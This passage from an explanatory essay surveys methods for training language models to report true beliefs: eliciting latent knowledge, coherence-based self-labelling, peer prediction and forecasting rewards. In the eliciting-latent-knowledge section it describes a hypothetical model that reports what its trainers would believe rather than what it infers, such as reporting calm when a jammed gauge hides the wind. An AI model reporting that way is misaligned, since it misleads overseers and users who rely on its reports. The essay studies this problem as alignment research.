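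The reward still depends on how well the model predicts the document. If 60 percent of authors repeat the proverb, a model rewarded only for matching the next token does best by predicting "No" every time, as it would at temperature zero. With the *RLP* reward, the best probability for "No" is still 0.60. A model might conclude in its chain of thought that lightning often strikes tall buildings repeatedly, then that most people don't know this, and predict the proverb. It would be rewarded for reasoning to the truth only to the extent that doing so helped it predict what the author wrote.

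### Answers that would satisfy the trainer

Labels from people supply knowledge that a corpus may lack, but only about things people can check. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues described the resulting problem as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has learned when the trainer can't see the answer.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads measurements from a weather station and answers questions about the weather. Suppose the trainers reward answers that agree with their own reading of the instruments, and every instrument works throughout training. One model might learn to report what it believes about the weather, and another what the trainers would conclude, but both would give the same answers and earn the same rewards.

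Later the wind gauge jams at zero, but the model can infer from the other measurements that it is windy. The honest model reports wind, while the other reports calm because the trainers would believe the gauge. The training answers did not determine which of the two models the trainers would get.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how often such training would produce a dishonest model, and honesty may be easier for some networks to learn. It also does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals, such as the truth probes, although the probes have trouble distinguishing true claims from popular ones.

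Friedl and colleagues say their result also covers Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that their Predictor must state its reasoning explicitly and give each statement a probability consistent with the others. They argue that an explanation that merely sounded plausible would therefore raise the loss. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because a network could hold beliefs it never states.

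### Labels without a labeller

Wen and colleagues tried to avoid the trainer's limits by using no outside labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, asks a base model to label a set of claims true or false so that the labels fit together. It gives each set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea. The second part counts pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

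The method can't try every possible set of labels, so it searches for one with a high score. It starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks another claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. To help it recover from a bad start, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. Finally, Wen and colleagues train the model on the resulting labels. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels.

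| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | Labels from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers to TruthfulQA questions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Judge solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (one person's label per item) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guess which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

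People scored only about 60 percent on the last task, so the method drew out an ability that training on human labels would have hidden. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

Coherence alone can't explain these results, which are impressive for a method with no answer key. Consider four claims: lightning can strike a tower twice, lightning never does, bats can see, and bats are blind. Labeling the first and third true is consistent, but so is labeling only the second and fourth true, though both are popular errors. The search favors whichever set of labels the model can predict more easily. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly concludes that, in theory,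 such methods work when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the source of the correct answers. The model's knowledge of what is true therefore comes from the original training text, and the method makes that knowledge easier to use.

Wen and colleagues showed one limit of their method by testing it on a preference they made up, for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than chance at picking the preferred poem in each pair, because nothing in the model pointed to that preference. They also couldn't check whether Llama's training text included the public benchmarks, although the data for the Claude experiment was not in that model's training text.

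In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests for methods of this kind. In one, each political statement had both a factual rating and a political leaning. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, most methods sorted the statements by leaning. Some methods also failed when nearly all the training examples were correct, or when a statement had no settled answer. Instead of Wen and colleagues' search, Canavan and colleagues tested a related method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. No method they tried reliably handled any of the three problems.

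Another approach, peer prediction, scores a model's answer by how well it helps predict other models' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) trains models to prefer their highest-scoring answers to their lowest-scoring ones, and proves that under its assumptions honest, informative answers do best. But an honest answer is only what the model believes, so models that share a misconception could all report it honestly.

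### Letting events decide

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a more fundamental objection in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that learning to imitate what people say provides no ground truth, because without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say will happen, whereas a system that acts in the world can predict what will happen, see what does happen and correct itself.

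Sutton is right about training on P, where the penalty depends only on what the author wrote. Forecasting can supply the missing feedback from the world, because the model states the probability of an event and training rewards it according to whether the event happens. Developers don't have to wait months for the results, because they can use events that took place after the model's training text ends and hide everything published later. Those outcomes are already fixed, so the model can't earn a reward by influencing them.

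Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B this way. Its Brier score improved by 27 percent, its calibration error halved, and it beat a version of Qwen about seven times its size. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on open-ended forecasting questions made from news. The model's calibration improved on forecasting and also on tests of science and factual knowledge.

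In those experiments, the trainers chose the evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to search for it, which let them divide a forecaster's error into an information gap, such as never finding an important opinion poll, and a reporting gap, such as finding the poll but saying 95 percent when it supports only 70. Their model's Brier score, which adds up the errors over all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Giving every outcome an equal chance would score 0.771 and 0.680. By having models make forecasts from evidence that other models had gathered, they found that training had improved both the search and the use of what it found.

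Small details of the reward can affect calibration. A common training method divides each reward by how much the rewards vary within a group of attempts. Ye and colleagues proved that this can change the probability the model learns to report. Suppose the evidence supports 70 percent, and the scores vary half as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. The method then acts as though the odds were 0.7 to 0.15 instead of 0.7 to 0.3, which raises the probability to about 82 percent. In their experiments, removing the division improved the probabilities but barely changed how often the model's favorite outcome was right.

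In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model could search the web, but a filter removed pages dated after each question's cutoff. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it gave a forecast on nearly every question, up from 79 percent. It also made 2.25 search attempts per question, down from 3.8.

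The trained model had a Brier score of 0.254 (lower is better), slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and three other commercial models. But on these questions, none of the models beat the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent, and the market price scored 0.189. When the models could see the price, they moved their forecasts toward it, and none reliably beat it.

In a version without search or prices, training still cut the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.103, so most of the gain in calibration seems to come from the reward. Evidence matters more for overall skill. Afifi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeen and colleagues in which training improved a model's forecasting score by seven points when it had research material to read and by three when it didn't.

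Forecasting tournaments test complete systems on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining gap was far from statistically significant. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a forecaster who works with a company that builds these systems judges them close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had doubted that they could compete.

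Forecasting rewards contributed little to these results. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the most successful approach so far has combined an ordinary commercial model with a system for gathering evidence. As far as its writers knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. The best systems also compare the work of several models or use data that the public can't easily get.

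Sutton's objection therefore doesn't rule out accurate beliefs in a system that began by imitating text. These models got most of their knowledge from predicting text, other training helped them reason with it, and search brought it up to date. Outcomes then provide a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone wrote. But this standard applies only to questions that events settle, and a forecast for 2060 can't be rewarded today.

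### Choosing examples of wisdom

Three siblings disagree about how to divide their mother's house. Her will divides everything equally, but one sibling gave up a career to care for her. A model trained on outcomes might forecast quite well whether an unequal division would lead to a lawsuit. It could also learn to say how unsure it was and to ask about any sibling who hadn't spoken. But no outcome would show whether the carer deserves more.

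The trainers could wait five years and reward the advice if the siblings were still on good terms, but that would mean deciding in advance that peace matters more than fairness. They could instead train the model on replies by respected mediators. Different mediators would divide the house differently, though, so someone would have to decide whose replies to include.

The other methods have the same difficulty. Scientist AI could record that a judge called an equal division fair, but Bengio and colleagues say they can't guarantee it would converge on moral truth, if there is any. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write down the principles, let the model label which replies follow them, and check that it has understood the principles as intended. This saves people a lot of labelling, but they still have to choose the principles and decide what the model should say when two of them, such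 as fairness and family peace, conflict.
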